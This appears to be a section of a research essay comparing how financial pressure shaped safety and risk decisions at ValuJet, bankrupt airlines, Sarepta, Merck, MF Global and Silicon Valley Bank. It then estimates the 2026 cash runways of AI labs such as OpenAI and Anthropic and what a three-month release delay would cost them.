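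The fire started among more than 140 oxygen generators, devices that produce oxygen by a chemical reaction and get very hot. ValuJet's maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had not fitted the plastic caps that would have kept the generators from going off, according to AviationPros' *Low fare airlines 10 years after ValuJet Flight 592*. Staff had marked them as empty and packed them in cardboard boxes without hazard labels, Time reported.

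The NTSB found that ValuJet had not ensured that its own employees and those of its contractor knew about its ban on carrying hazardous materials. It also blamed the FAA for failing to monitor the airline's heavy maintenance properly and for responding inadequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators. Lopez reported for Flight International that investigators listed failures "from federal regulators, to airline managers in the board room" and down to the shop floor.

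The FAA had noticed that ValuJet was growing too fast. On February 29, ten weeks before the crash, it told the airline to get approval before adding any more planes or routes. ValuJet announced that it was slowing down to "smooth out some rough edges" but did not mention the FAA's restriction, according to documents that Lopez obtained. An FAA manager said that three months before the crash he had called for a review of the airline's permission to fly, and that his superiors ignored the report.

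Neither of these warnings predicted a fire in a cargo hold, though both look decisive in hindsight. Judging whether the FAA should have grounded ValuJet would also require knowing how often FAA managers wrote such reports about airlines that never had a serious accident.

At ValuJet, the checks that should have revealed the danger failed. Whoever loaded the boxes marked as empty would have thought them safer than they were, and may have accepted no more risk than usual. The managers, however, decided to expand faster than they could supervise their contractors. That decision could have led to the same missing checks as a shortage of money, so poor supervision found after an accident isn't enough to show that the airline was in financial trouble.

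### US airlines in bankruptcy after 2001

Several of the largest US airlines, including United, US Airways, Delta and Northwest, went bankrupt after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. By November 2005 eight airlines with 35% of the industry's capacity were in bankruptcy. Yet no large US airline had had a fatal accident in four years, according to *Aviation Safety* (Mead, 2005), the Transportation Department inspector general's testimony to the Senate.

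The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined five large airlines, three of which were in or near bankruptcy. Between 2001 and 2003 they cut 9,920 pilots and 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities. Large airlines also sent more maintenance to outside companies, which received 53% of their maintenance spending, up from 37% in 1996.

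The auditors found problems that did not show up in the accident record. At one bankrupt airline that had laid off mechanics, staff at two major facilities repaired parts or inspected repairs without the right qualifications. This went on for at least ten months before the FAA noticed. Its inspectors had suspected such a problem but had not finished their planned inspections. At another airline, or possibly the same one, they thought stress and fatigue might have contributed to a series of incidents, because pilots were flying extra hours to make up for large pay cuts. Stamolampros found no link between employees' dissatisfaction and accidents, but tired pilots could make more mistakes even if managers' safety decisions stayed the same.

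Similar problems appeared at growing airlines, so financial trouble was not the only condition under which checks suffered. At one low-cost airline, the auditors found mistakes in four of five weight and balance calculations, which the responsible employee had not had time to check. None of the mistakes was large enough to endanger a flight. At another, which had increased its operations by 35% in three years, the auditors found 23 unlogged defects on two planes, and the airline's own inspection of those planes then found 123 more. A third had cut its number of mechanics by 14% while its fleet was growing.

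Mead suggested that newer planes, better technology, backup systems and closer monitoring of flight data had kept flying safe. The five large airlines had retired 664 planes, probably including many of their oldest. Layoffs usually begin with the newest employees, so the remaining pilots and mechanics may have been more experienced on average, although some mechanics had to move to planes they did not know. FAA inspectors also watched the three airlines in or near bankruptcy more closely than the other two.

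The absence of fatal accidents is good evidence that bankruptcy did not cause a collapse in safety, but it provides little evidence about a moderate increase in danger. Suppose that the bankrupt airlines made three million flights during those years and that a healthy airline has one fatal accident per five million flights. The chance of no fatal accidents would then have been 55% if bankruptcy made no difference, 30% if it doubled the danger, and about 0.2% if it made flying ten times as dangerous.

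The record also covers only large airlines, whose share of seats fell from 62% to 48% between 2000 and 2005 as low-cost and regional airlines expanded. Small airlines had fatal crashes in these years, including the January 2003 crash of a plane that Air Midwest was operating for US Airways, which was then in bankruptcy.

In August 2006, the year after Mead's testimony, a plane belonging to Comair, Delta's regional airline, took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Comair was in bankruptcy and was seeking concessions from its flight attendants, and five days before the crash Delta had said it was inviting bids for some of its regional flying, according to The Vindicator's *Deadly crash puts regional carrier in worse trouble*. The NTSB (2007) concluded that the pilots had failed to check where they were and had lost track of the plane's position during a conversation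 unrelated to the flight. Nothing in that finding suggests that they knew they were taking a risk. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for not requiring specific clearance for every runway crossing, but did not name Comair's finances as a cause.

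## Investigated cases in drug companies and finance

Air crash investigators have to explain why a plane came down, so they seldom examine the airline's debts. Listed companies publish their debts, and when a bank or broker fails, regulators and trustees also read its messages and committee papers. These records let us compare a disputed decision with the money that depended on it in four cases from medicine and finance.

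### Sarepta Therapeutics

Sarepta, a drug company in Massachusetts, sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys a child's muscles and eventually kills. Elevidys uses a modified virus to carry a replacement gene into the muscles. In March and June 2025, Sarepta announced that two patients had died of acute liver failure after treatment, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Neither could walk. After the second death, Sarepta stopped shipping the drug for patients who could not walk but kept supplying those who could. The dispute over that second group took place in July:

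- On July 16, Sarepta (2025) announced about 500 layoffs, 36% of its staff. It also agreed to a boxed warning about liver failure on the drug's label.
- On July 17, journalists revealed a third death, of a 51-year-old man who had received a different Sarepta gene therapy in a trial. Sarepta told investors the next day.
- On July 18, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, a "highly unusual move" according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).
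- On July 21, Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the end of the next day, as the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy reported in *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025).
- By July 30, Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

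Sarepta gave medical reasons for refusing. It saw no new or changed safety signals among patients who could walk, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), and the man who died had received another product, made by a different process and given at a different dose. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) added that the company had already stopped supplying patients who could not walk while experts considered an extra drug to suppress the immune system. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, later said that patients were "losing muscle daily", Clinical Trials Arena reported, so a pause would also do harm.

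The FDA had reason to connect the deaths, because both therapies use the same virus. In June it had granted Sarepta a special designation for that shared technology. It revoked the designation after the third death, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). A lack of new safety signals is weak evidence about a rare harm. If 700 patients who could walk had taken the drug and none had died of liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 230. Some families would accept such a risk to slow a fatal disease, so Sarepta and the FDA could have agreed on the risk and still disagreed about shipping.

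Sarepta depended heavily on Elevidys, which brought in $282 million in the second quarter of 2025, or 55% of the company's product revenue. Sarepta had about $850 million in cash and investments and more than $1 billion of debt due in 2027, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta, with $1B in debts due in 2027, weighs efficiency measures*. The July 16 announcement presented the layoffs as a way to repay that debt and keep access to a $600 million credit line. The announcement did not list the lenders' conditions, but it suggests that Sarepta thought it could lose the credit line if it did not cut costs.

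A short pause could not have ruined Sarepta. Managers expected at least $500 million a year from patients who could walk, according to Finviz's *Sarepta Soars on Q2 Earnings & Sales Beat, Resumes Elevidys Deliveries*, which is about $10 million a week. Losing the drug for good would have been far more serious. Sarepta's other drugs earned about $920 million a year, and it planned to cut its yearly spending on research, sales and administration to between $800 million and $900 million. After manufacturing costs and interest, it would have had little or nothing to add to its $850 million before the debt fell due. Managers may have feared that even a short pause would scare off doctors, parents and lenders, or become permanent.

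The threat of financial failure is a plausible reason for Sarepta's refusal, but the public evidence does not establish that it was the reason. In June, when it had the same debts, Sarepta had stopped selling to patients who could not walk. A rich company that read the data in the same way might also have refused. To show that the debt mattered, an investigator would need messages or minutes from the few days around the refusal.

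The evidence about why Sarepta changed its mind is better. When Ingram agreed to the pause, he cited no new medical evidence and said that a productive relationship with the FDA required the pause. Sarepta may have estimated the risk to be the same on Monday as on Friday but decided that defying the regulator would hurt the company more than it had thought.

MarketBeat reported that analysts criticized Sarepta for announcing the layoffs and the new warning without disclosing the third death. In the same announcement, Sarepta paused most of its gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the man had, and presented the pause as a way to save money. Investors who read it would have had an incomplete picture of the danger, whatever Sarepta's managers believed.

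### Merck and Vioxx

Merck had no comparable financial trouble when critics accused it of reading safety evidence too favorably. In 2003 it made a profit of $6.8 billion on sales of $22.5 billion. Its painkiller Vioxx accounted for about $2.5 billion, or 11%, of those sales.

In 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx was dangerous. This was biologically plausible, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx had no effect on heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of them, while aspirin typically prevents about a third.

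The published article on the trial counted 17 heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* objected that at least two of the authors had known about three more before publication. The authors replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. That date was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better.

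VIGOR could not settle the question because nobody in it took a placebo. In APPROVe, a later Merck trial with a placebo group, 46 of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking the placebo. After the trial's outside monitoring board recommended stopping it, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits, without admitting fault.

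The Vioxx case shows that a company can be accused of letting money affect its judgments about safety without being in danger of closing. A drug worth $2.5 billion a year gave Merck's managers a strong reason to prefer the reassuring naproxen explanation, but the case does not prove that money influenced the company's scientists. They may have believed that explanation. The FDA also had the VIGOR results, and in 2002 it added a warning but left the drug on sale. An investigation that Merck's directors commissioned cleared its executives, though the directors had an interest in that conclusion.

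Merck's wealth may have mattered more in the decision to withdraw Vioxx. Merck could withdraw the drug within days of the monitoring board's advice and remain profitable, whereas Sarepta could not be sure of surviving without Elevidys. But Merck also had much clearer evidence, from APPROVe, than Sarepta had about Elevidys patients who could walk, so comparing the two decisions does not isolate the effect of money.

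### MF Global

MF Global was a New York broker that handled futures trades for its customers. In February 2008, it lost $141 million overnight to unauthorized trading, and two credit downgrades followed. A broker depends on its credit rating because customers and lenders can leave within days. That August, the firm hired Michael Roseman as chief risk officer to improve its controls. *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (Roseman, 2012), his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes how those controls worked under Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs who became MF Global's chief executive in 2010.

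Corzine had taken over a money-losing business, as a spokesman stressed in The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*. One of his remedies was to buy the bonds of troubled European governments with borrowed money. The firm used a "repo-to-maturity", a loan that uses the bond as collateral and falls due when the bond does. If it bought $1 billion of bonds that paid 4% a year for 18 months and borrowed the money at 1.5%, it would gain $37.5 million. Accounting rules let the firm record this gain immediately, before the cash arrived. If the bonds then fell 5% in price, the lender could demand $50 million in cash as extra security, known as margin. The firm could therefore report a profit while running out of cash.

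The table shows how the position grew. The 2010 figures are from Roseman. The last row is from the report by Louis Freeh, the trustee for the bankrupt parent company, as described by Financial Advisor.

| Date | Position or limit | Chief risk officer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Under $500 million | Within the firm's accepted level of risk |
| June–July 2010 | Limit of $1 billion | Warned about default but agreed to the limit |
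| Mid-September 2010 | $1.5–2 billion | Growing concern; asked for the board to decide |
| Late October 2010 | $3.5–4 billion | Warned that the firm could run short of cash |
| November 2010 | Board raised the limit to $4.75 billion | Presented the request along with crisis scenarios |
| Summer 2011 | $8.3 billion by the end of August | New risk officer advised buying no more and hedging |

(Freeh put the position at only $400 million in mid-September 2010, probably because he counted only repo-to-maturity trades.)

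Roseman and Corzine first disagreed about whether the governments would default. Corzine was right about that, since Italy, Spain, Portugal and Ireland went on to repay such bonds. By October, Roseman was more worried that many lenders would demand margin at the same time. Corzine and others, including some directors at the November meeting, challenged his scenarios as implausible. The dispute was therefore partly about how great the risk was. But the firm raised its limit almost fivefold in about five months while its risk officer's warnings grew stronger, which looks more like a greater willingness to take risk.

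In January 2011, MF Global replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman. Members of Congress suggested that the firm had dismissed Roseman for objecting and hired a "yes man", which Stockman denied, according to *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*. Roseman gave no reason for the replacement in his written testimony. By the summer, Stockman too was recommending that the firm stop buying the bonds, and managers ignored him. His advice supports his denial and suggests that the evidence against the trades did not depend on who held the job.

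In late October 2011, MF Global reported a quarterly loss of $191.6 million and rating agencies cut its debt to junk. In its final week before bankruptcy, it had to pay more than $200 million in extra margin on the European bonds alone, according to SIPC, the body that protects customers of failed US brokers. It filed on October 31, with about $1.6 billion of its customers' money missing. A congressional investigation accused Corzine of a "dereliction of his duty", City A.M. reported in *CEO blamed for MF Global*.

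Weak financial controls contributed to the failure. James Giddens, the trustee for the brokerage, MF Global Inc., found that the firm had never built a system to track its available cash accurately in real time. According to Fortune (2013), Freeh concluded that executives probably did not know they had used customers' money, or how close they were to running out. He did not claim that Corzine had approved the use of that money. The firm took a risk its risk officers opposed, and it spent too little on systems that would have shown how bad its position had become.

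MF Global probably fits gambling for resurrection better than the other three cases. Roseman recalled that the firm considered expanding the trades partly because of "the importance of generating earnings". Without profits, it could have lost its credit rating and then its customers. But CBS News reported in *MF Global trustee* that Corzine also wanted to turn the broker into an investment bank, so he might have made the same bet at a healthy firm. The main accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. Roseman was defending his own work, and a bankruptcy trustee who finds managers at fault can sue them for money to repay creditors.

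### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank also disputed a measure of risk, but it changed the calculation instead of the limit. Its customers were mostly technology and life-science companies. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, mainly mortgage securities backed by US government agencies. These bonds rarely default, but they lose value when interest rates rise.

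The bank tracked this danger with a measure called economic value of equity, the present value of what it owned minus the present value of what it owed. Its policy limited how far this value could fall in the model if interest rates rose. For a rise of one percentage point, the inner limit was a fall of 8% and the outer limit was 10%. *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, by bankregblog, quotes these figures from a court filing by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the failed bank. The bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

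The result depends on how long the bank expects customers to keep their deposits. A deposit that pays no interest is a cheap loan to the bank. It becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, especially if the customer leaves it there for years. Suppose a bank has assets of $200 billion and deposits of $180 billion, so its equity is $20 billion. A duration of four years means a one-point rise in rates lowers a value by about 4%. The two rows below differ only in the assumed duration of the deposits.

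| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits owed | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 years | $8.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion (13%) |
| 3.6 years | $8.0 billion | $6.5 billion | $1.5 billion (7.6%) |

In the first row the bank breaches both limits, and in the second it breaches neither, although it has not sold a single bond.

Silicon Valley Bank made a similar change in April 2022. The FDIC alleges that the bank raised its assumption about how long deposits would stay from 5.5 to 12 years because the chief financial officer insisted on it. The bank had a consultant's study to support this, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the new assumption as unsubstantiated. Many of the deposits were recent, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising. The change brought the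 bank back within its limits only briefly.

The bank faced no obvious threat of failure at the time. Its net interest income had just risen by 15.2% in a quarter, according to SVB Financial Group's *1Q22 Earnings Release*. In August, supervisors still rated its capital and earnings as satisfactory, and its credit ratings were stable until March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. At the end of 2022 its main capital ratio was 12%, compared with 10% at similar banks, though this ratio excluded losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity.

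Pressure on earnings is a better explanation. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, but not on any measure of risk. In March 2022 the bank began to sell its hedges, contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. According to the FDIC's filing, the chief financial officer told the chair that the first sale would produce gains of almost $55 million and add almost $19 million to that year's net interest income.

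The sale of the hedges is also evidence about what managers believed. They worried that rates would fall, and selling protection against a rise made sense if they expected that. Managers who secretly thought the bank's risk was higher than reported would have had reason to keep the hedges. The sale therefore suggests motivated reasoning or a bad forecast more than deliberate misreporting, although it also raised profits, so managers might have wanted it anyway.

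The bank's position was much worse by the autumn. Its unrealized losses on bonds grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). At the end of August, a stress test showed the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of crisis. In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the required cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's reviewers could not establish why managers made the changes. That month the bank also approved a $294 million dividend to its parent company. Managers might have approved it because they thought the bank was safe, or because they wanted to support the parent while they still could.

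Silicon Valley Bank's survival was clearly under threat only from about the end of February 2023. Around then, the rating agency Moody's warned the chief executive, Gregory Becker, that it might cut the bank's bonds to junk, according to The Press Democrat's *Inside the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank's annual report, published on February 24, left out the economic-value measure after ten years of including it, Bloomberg Law found. On March 8 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

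The FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors in January 2025, as Claims Journal reported in *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025). A judge let the case proceed that October but did not decide whether the allegations were true, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). No one can be sure that the model change caused the failure. The bank had breached its limits for years without fixing the problem, so it might have kept the same bonds even if the model had continued to show a breach.

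### Who had the evidence and who could overrule it

| Case | Who had the adverse evidence | Who could overrule it | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarepta | The company and the FDA | Sarepta's managers, until they gave way to the FDA | 55% of product revenue, with over $1 billion of debt due in 2027 |
| Merck | The company and the FDA | Merck's managers, unless the FDA forced them to act | 11% of sales; no threat to survival |
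| MF Global | The risk officer, chief executive and board | The chief executive and board | Profits needed to protect its credit rating |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Finance and risk staff, the board's risk committee and supervisors | The chief financial officer and the committees overseeing risk | Earnings and bonuses in April 2022; the bank's survival by March 2023 |

In all four cases, people with the power to act had seen the adverse evidence. This differs from ValuJet, where nobody who loaded the boxes seems to have known what was in them, and it fits poorly with the idea that financial threat mainly keeps information from decision-makers. Silicon Valley Bank is a partial exception, because the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board about the breaches, though the board's risk committee knew.

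Giving the risk officer direct access to the directors did not solve the problem either. At MF Global, Roseman reported to the chief executive but also presented his scenarios to the board, which approved the higher limit anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee hired the risk officer and could dismiss her, according to Fortune (2023). The officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down in April 2022, the month of the model change. The inspector general attributes her departure to managers' doubts about her experience, while her lawyers say that the bank had received sound advice. Neither links her departure to the model.

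Two of the four companies were under survival pressure or close to it when they made the disputed decisions. The other two, Merck and Silicon Valley Bank, had only large profits to protect, so survival pressure is not a necessary cause of misreading evidence. Four notorious cases are not enough to establish how often either kind of company does so.

The cases differ more in how regulators responded to the evidence. Silicon Valley Bank discussed its assumption that deposits would stay longer with Federal Reserve supervisors in January 2022, three months before adopting it. The assumption did not match the bank's own experience, but the supervisors recorded no concern. The FDA made its request to Sarepta public on the day the company refused it, and Sarepta complied three days later.

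## How close AI labs are to running out of money

Sarepta's public accounts showed how much it owed and when it had to pay. Among the leading US AI labs, only Anthropic publishes comparable accounts for its own business, and it has done so only since October 2026. OpenAI is still private, so most figures about it come from investors and insiders who talk to journalists. Those figures still show that OpenAI depends on new outside money far more than its main rivals do.

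### OpenAI

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic, using earlier figures for OpenAI (刘, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 2026) and figures for Anthropic from Rijo (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

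| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | −$13.5 billion | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

An operating loss can include expenses that use no cash. OpenAI's third-quarter loss, for example, includes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter. To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. OpenAI forecasts an average of $10 billion a quarter for 2027, so it expects the burn to slow.

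The forecast also assumes that revenue will triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion. The rise to $35 billion is nearly as steep, since revenue was $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). But OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, 虎嗅网 reports. If it rose in a straight line from there, it would have to reach $160 billion by the end of 2027 for that year's revenue to total $105 billion.

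OpenAI files no public accounts, so the table shows its runway for assumed amounts of cash, without new funding or any unused credit. The middle column assumes that OpenAI burns $40 billion in 2027, as forecast. The last column assumes that revenue doubles instead of tripling while costs stay as planned, which raises the burn to $75 billion. The assumption about costs is somewhat pessimistic, because OpenAI would need fewer computers if it had fewer customers.

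| Cash at the start of 2027 | Runway if the forecast holds | Runway if revenue only doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 6 months | 3 months |
| $40 billion | 12 months | 6 months |
| $80 billion | 24 months | 13 months |

US auditors look one year ahead when they decide whether to doubt a company's survival. OpenAI could only just cover that year with $40 billion, but $80 billion would let it wait for a better market.

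OpenAI is trying to close a $20 billion funding round, the same amount as in the first row. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company sought $30 billion in September at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but cut the target because investors showed too little interest. The valuation is now $1.25 trillion. By November 6 OpenAI had raised about $11 billion, and it has since given investors more time. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because no major credit agency has rated it, Dina reports.

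OpenAI will need the most money in later years. In July it told investors that it would spend $856 billion on computing, up from the $600 billion it gave in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, an average of nearly $56 billion a year. OpenAI could presumably drop some of the planned $856 billion in spending, but its contract with the cloud company Oracle, worth about $300 billion, would be harder to get out of.

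A bankruptcy score would show little of this, and a study that measured distress by leverage would class OpenAI among the safest companies in its sample. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI had no debt and was spending just $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. Much of the borrowing is on its suppliers' books. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for one in Ohio. 虎嗅网 reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on December 4 as worries about OpenAI grew.

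### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Landymore gives $81 billion, probably for the public offering alone, while 虎嗅网 gives nearly $120 billion, including a simultaneous private share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave a price range that implied the company would raise only $56 billion to $63 billion.

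Anthropic was not short of money at the end of September, when it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion in its history and still held $131 billion of it. He also points out that its large net losses came mostly from an accounting rule, under which it books a loss when its rising value makes its convertible notes worth more.

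Its commitments are enormous, however. Anthropic has signed purchase agreements and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) breaks the total down:

- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026.
- Nearly half falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year.
- About $213.8 billion belongs to agreements that either can be ended or depend on conditions not yet met.

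EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year, it would nearly cover the first year's payments. After that, the payments due by the end of 2030 would average about $114 billion a year. Revenue would be about $46 billion a year short, before staff and other costs, but Anthropic would have about $250 billion in reserve, so it could probably survive several years without growth. On these figures, Anthropic is not under pressure to survive now, but it could be by 2030 if its revenue fell.

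Anthropic's prospectus gives a more cautious account, as prospectuses usually do. Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses its models, while many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. The company warned investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even a company worth $1.4 trillion would be what Shavell calls judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, if the disaster were large enough, so a healthy balance sheet does not remove the incentive to take too little care.

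### Labs with a parent company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their money from parent companies with very profitable advertising businesses, so neither has a cash runway of its own. A parent could cut its lab's budget, replace the lab's leaders or rush a release, but creditors cannot close the lab. The labs therefore face ordinary pressure on costs and results.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, so it earns something from a rival's growth. The other businesses make a sudden failure of xAI unlikely, but xAI is less secure than Google DeepMind because SpaceX has expensive projects of its own.

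### Why a lab's revenue is fragile

An AI lab's income is less steady than an airline's because the lab's customers can move to a better model within days. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the increase partly to demand for OpenAI's newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took 23.9% of customer spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra's share was 5.9% after the same number of days on the market. 虎嗅网 attributes the difference partly to competition. GPT-6 Astra was out for 19 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google later returned with strong, cheap models.

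The costs are much harder to change. A lab orders computing capacity years before it knows which model will run on it or how well that model will sell. If it orders too much, it pays for idle machines, and if it orders too little, it has to rent more at short notice. Anthropic did the latter in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that cost far more than its long-term contracts, and the expense helped turn a profit into a loss. Safety work needs the same machines, so a lab that is short of capacity can free some by doing less safety testing.

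The third peculiarity is that investors pay for growth that has not happened yet. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualized revenue, and Anthropic's valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 17 times its annualized revenue for October. If growth slows, a lab simultaneously has less revenue, needs more outside money and gets a worse price for its shares. Suppliers such as Oracle then find it harder to borrow on the lab's behalf.

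### What a three-month delay could cost

Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months and keep it there. OpenAI had expected about that much growth in the last quarter of 2026. If it released the model three months late, the same rise would come a quarter of a year later, and the lost revenue would be

$20 billion × 0.25 = $5 billion

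The loss could be much larger. If rivals released something better in the meantime, OpenAI might never get the extra $20 billion a year. Or the delay might hold up everything OpenAI has planned for 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year for three months before starting to climb toward $160 billion, OpenAI would take in about $81 billion that year instead of $105 billion. The last column shows how long the lost money would have lasted at a burn of $40 billion a year, assuming the delay saves no costs.

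| What the delay holds up | Revenue lost | Runway lost |
|---|---|---|
| One successful model | $5 billion | 1.5 months |
| One model that rivals overtake before its release | $20 billion in the first year | 6 months |
| All the growth planned for 2027 | $24 billion | 7 months |

The first row is the most likely scenario for a single delay, because a lab normally has other models on sale and can improve them while it waits. The last row is close to a worst case.

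Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If a delay held up three months of growth at that rate, Anthropic would lose about $7.5 billion, or 3% of its reserves. A $5 billion loss would be 6% of OpenAI's cash if it has $80 billion, but 25% if it has $20 billion. By comparison, the pump maker's delay would have used up a third of the company's cash.

So lost sales alone are unlikely to ruin either lab. As in the launch-or-delay calculation, the effect of waiting on the chance of funding matters more. If investors thought the delay only postponed growth and still paid 25 times annualized revenue, OpenAI would be worth $1.25 trillion without the new model and $1.75 trillion with it. To raise $40 billion, it would have to sell 3.2% of the company instead of 2.3%, a difference its owners could easily bear. But investors might not buy at all if they took the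 delay as a sign that OpenAI had stopped growing, and OpenAI is trying to close a funding round now and go public in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI's managers are already paying more attention to timing. 虎嗅网 reports that in early December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the main measure of success until the listing would be "time-discounted revenue", which favors work that brings in money soon. A safety test that takes three months and may find nothing would do badly on that measure. The football teams in Lehman's study also took more risks as time ran out, but they were losing, and OpenAI may not be.

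### Distress or growth

Landymore presents the stalled funding round as a sign of serious trouble. OpenAI used to raise more than it asked for. Now investors complain that its finances are opaque, and one adviser to wealthy clients found none who wanted to take part. Investors also remember OpenAI telling them in September that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before. Landymore adds that AI companies in general had lost value by then, so some of the reluctance has little to do with OpenAI.

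The same accounts can also be read as those of a young company growing very fast. 金融界 points out that, excluding pay in stock, OpenAI's loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Revenue grew by almost half in three months, and more than half of revenue now comes from businesses. Investors put in $11 billion at a valuation that few companies have ever reached. Even if that valuation fell by two-thirds, to about $400 billion, OpenAI could cover its forecast cash burn for 2027 by selling a 10% stake. It could also cut spending on projects such as its own chips and consumer devices.

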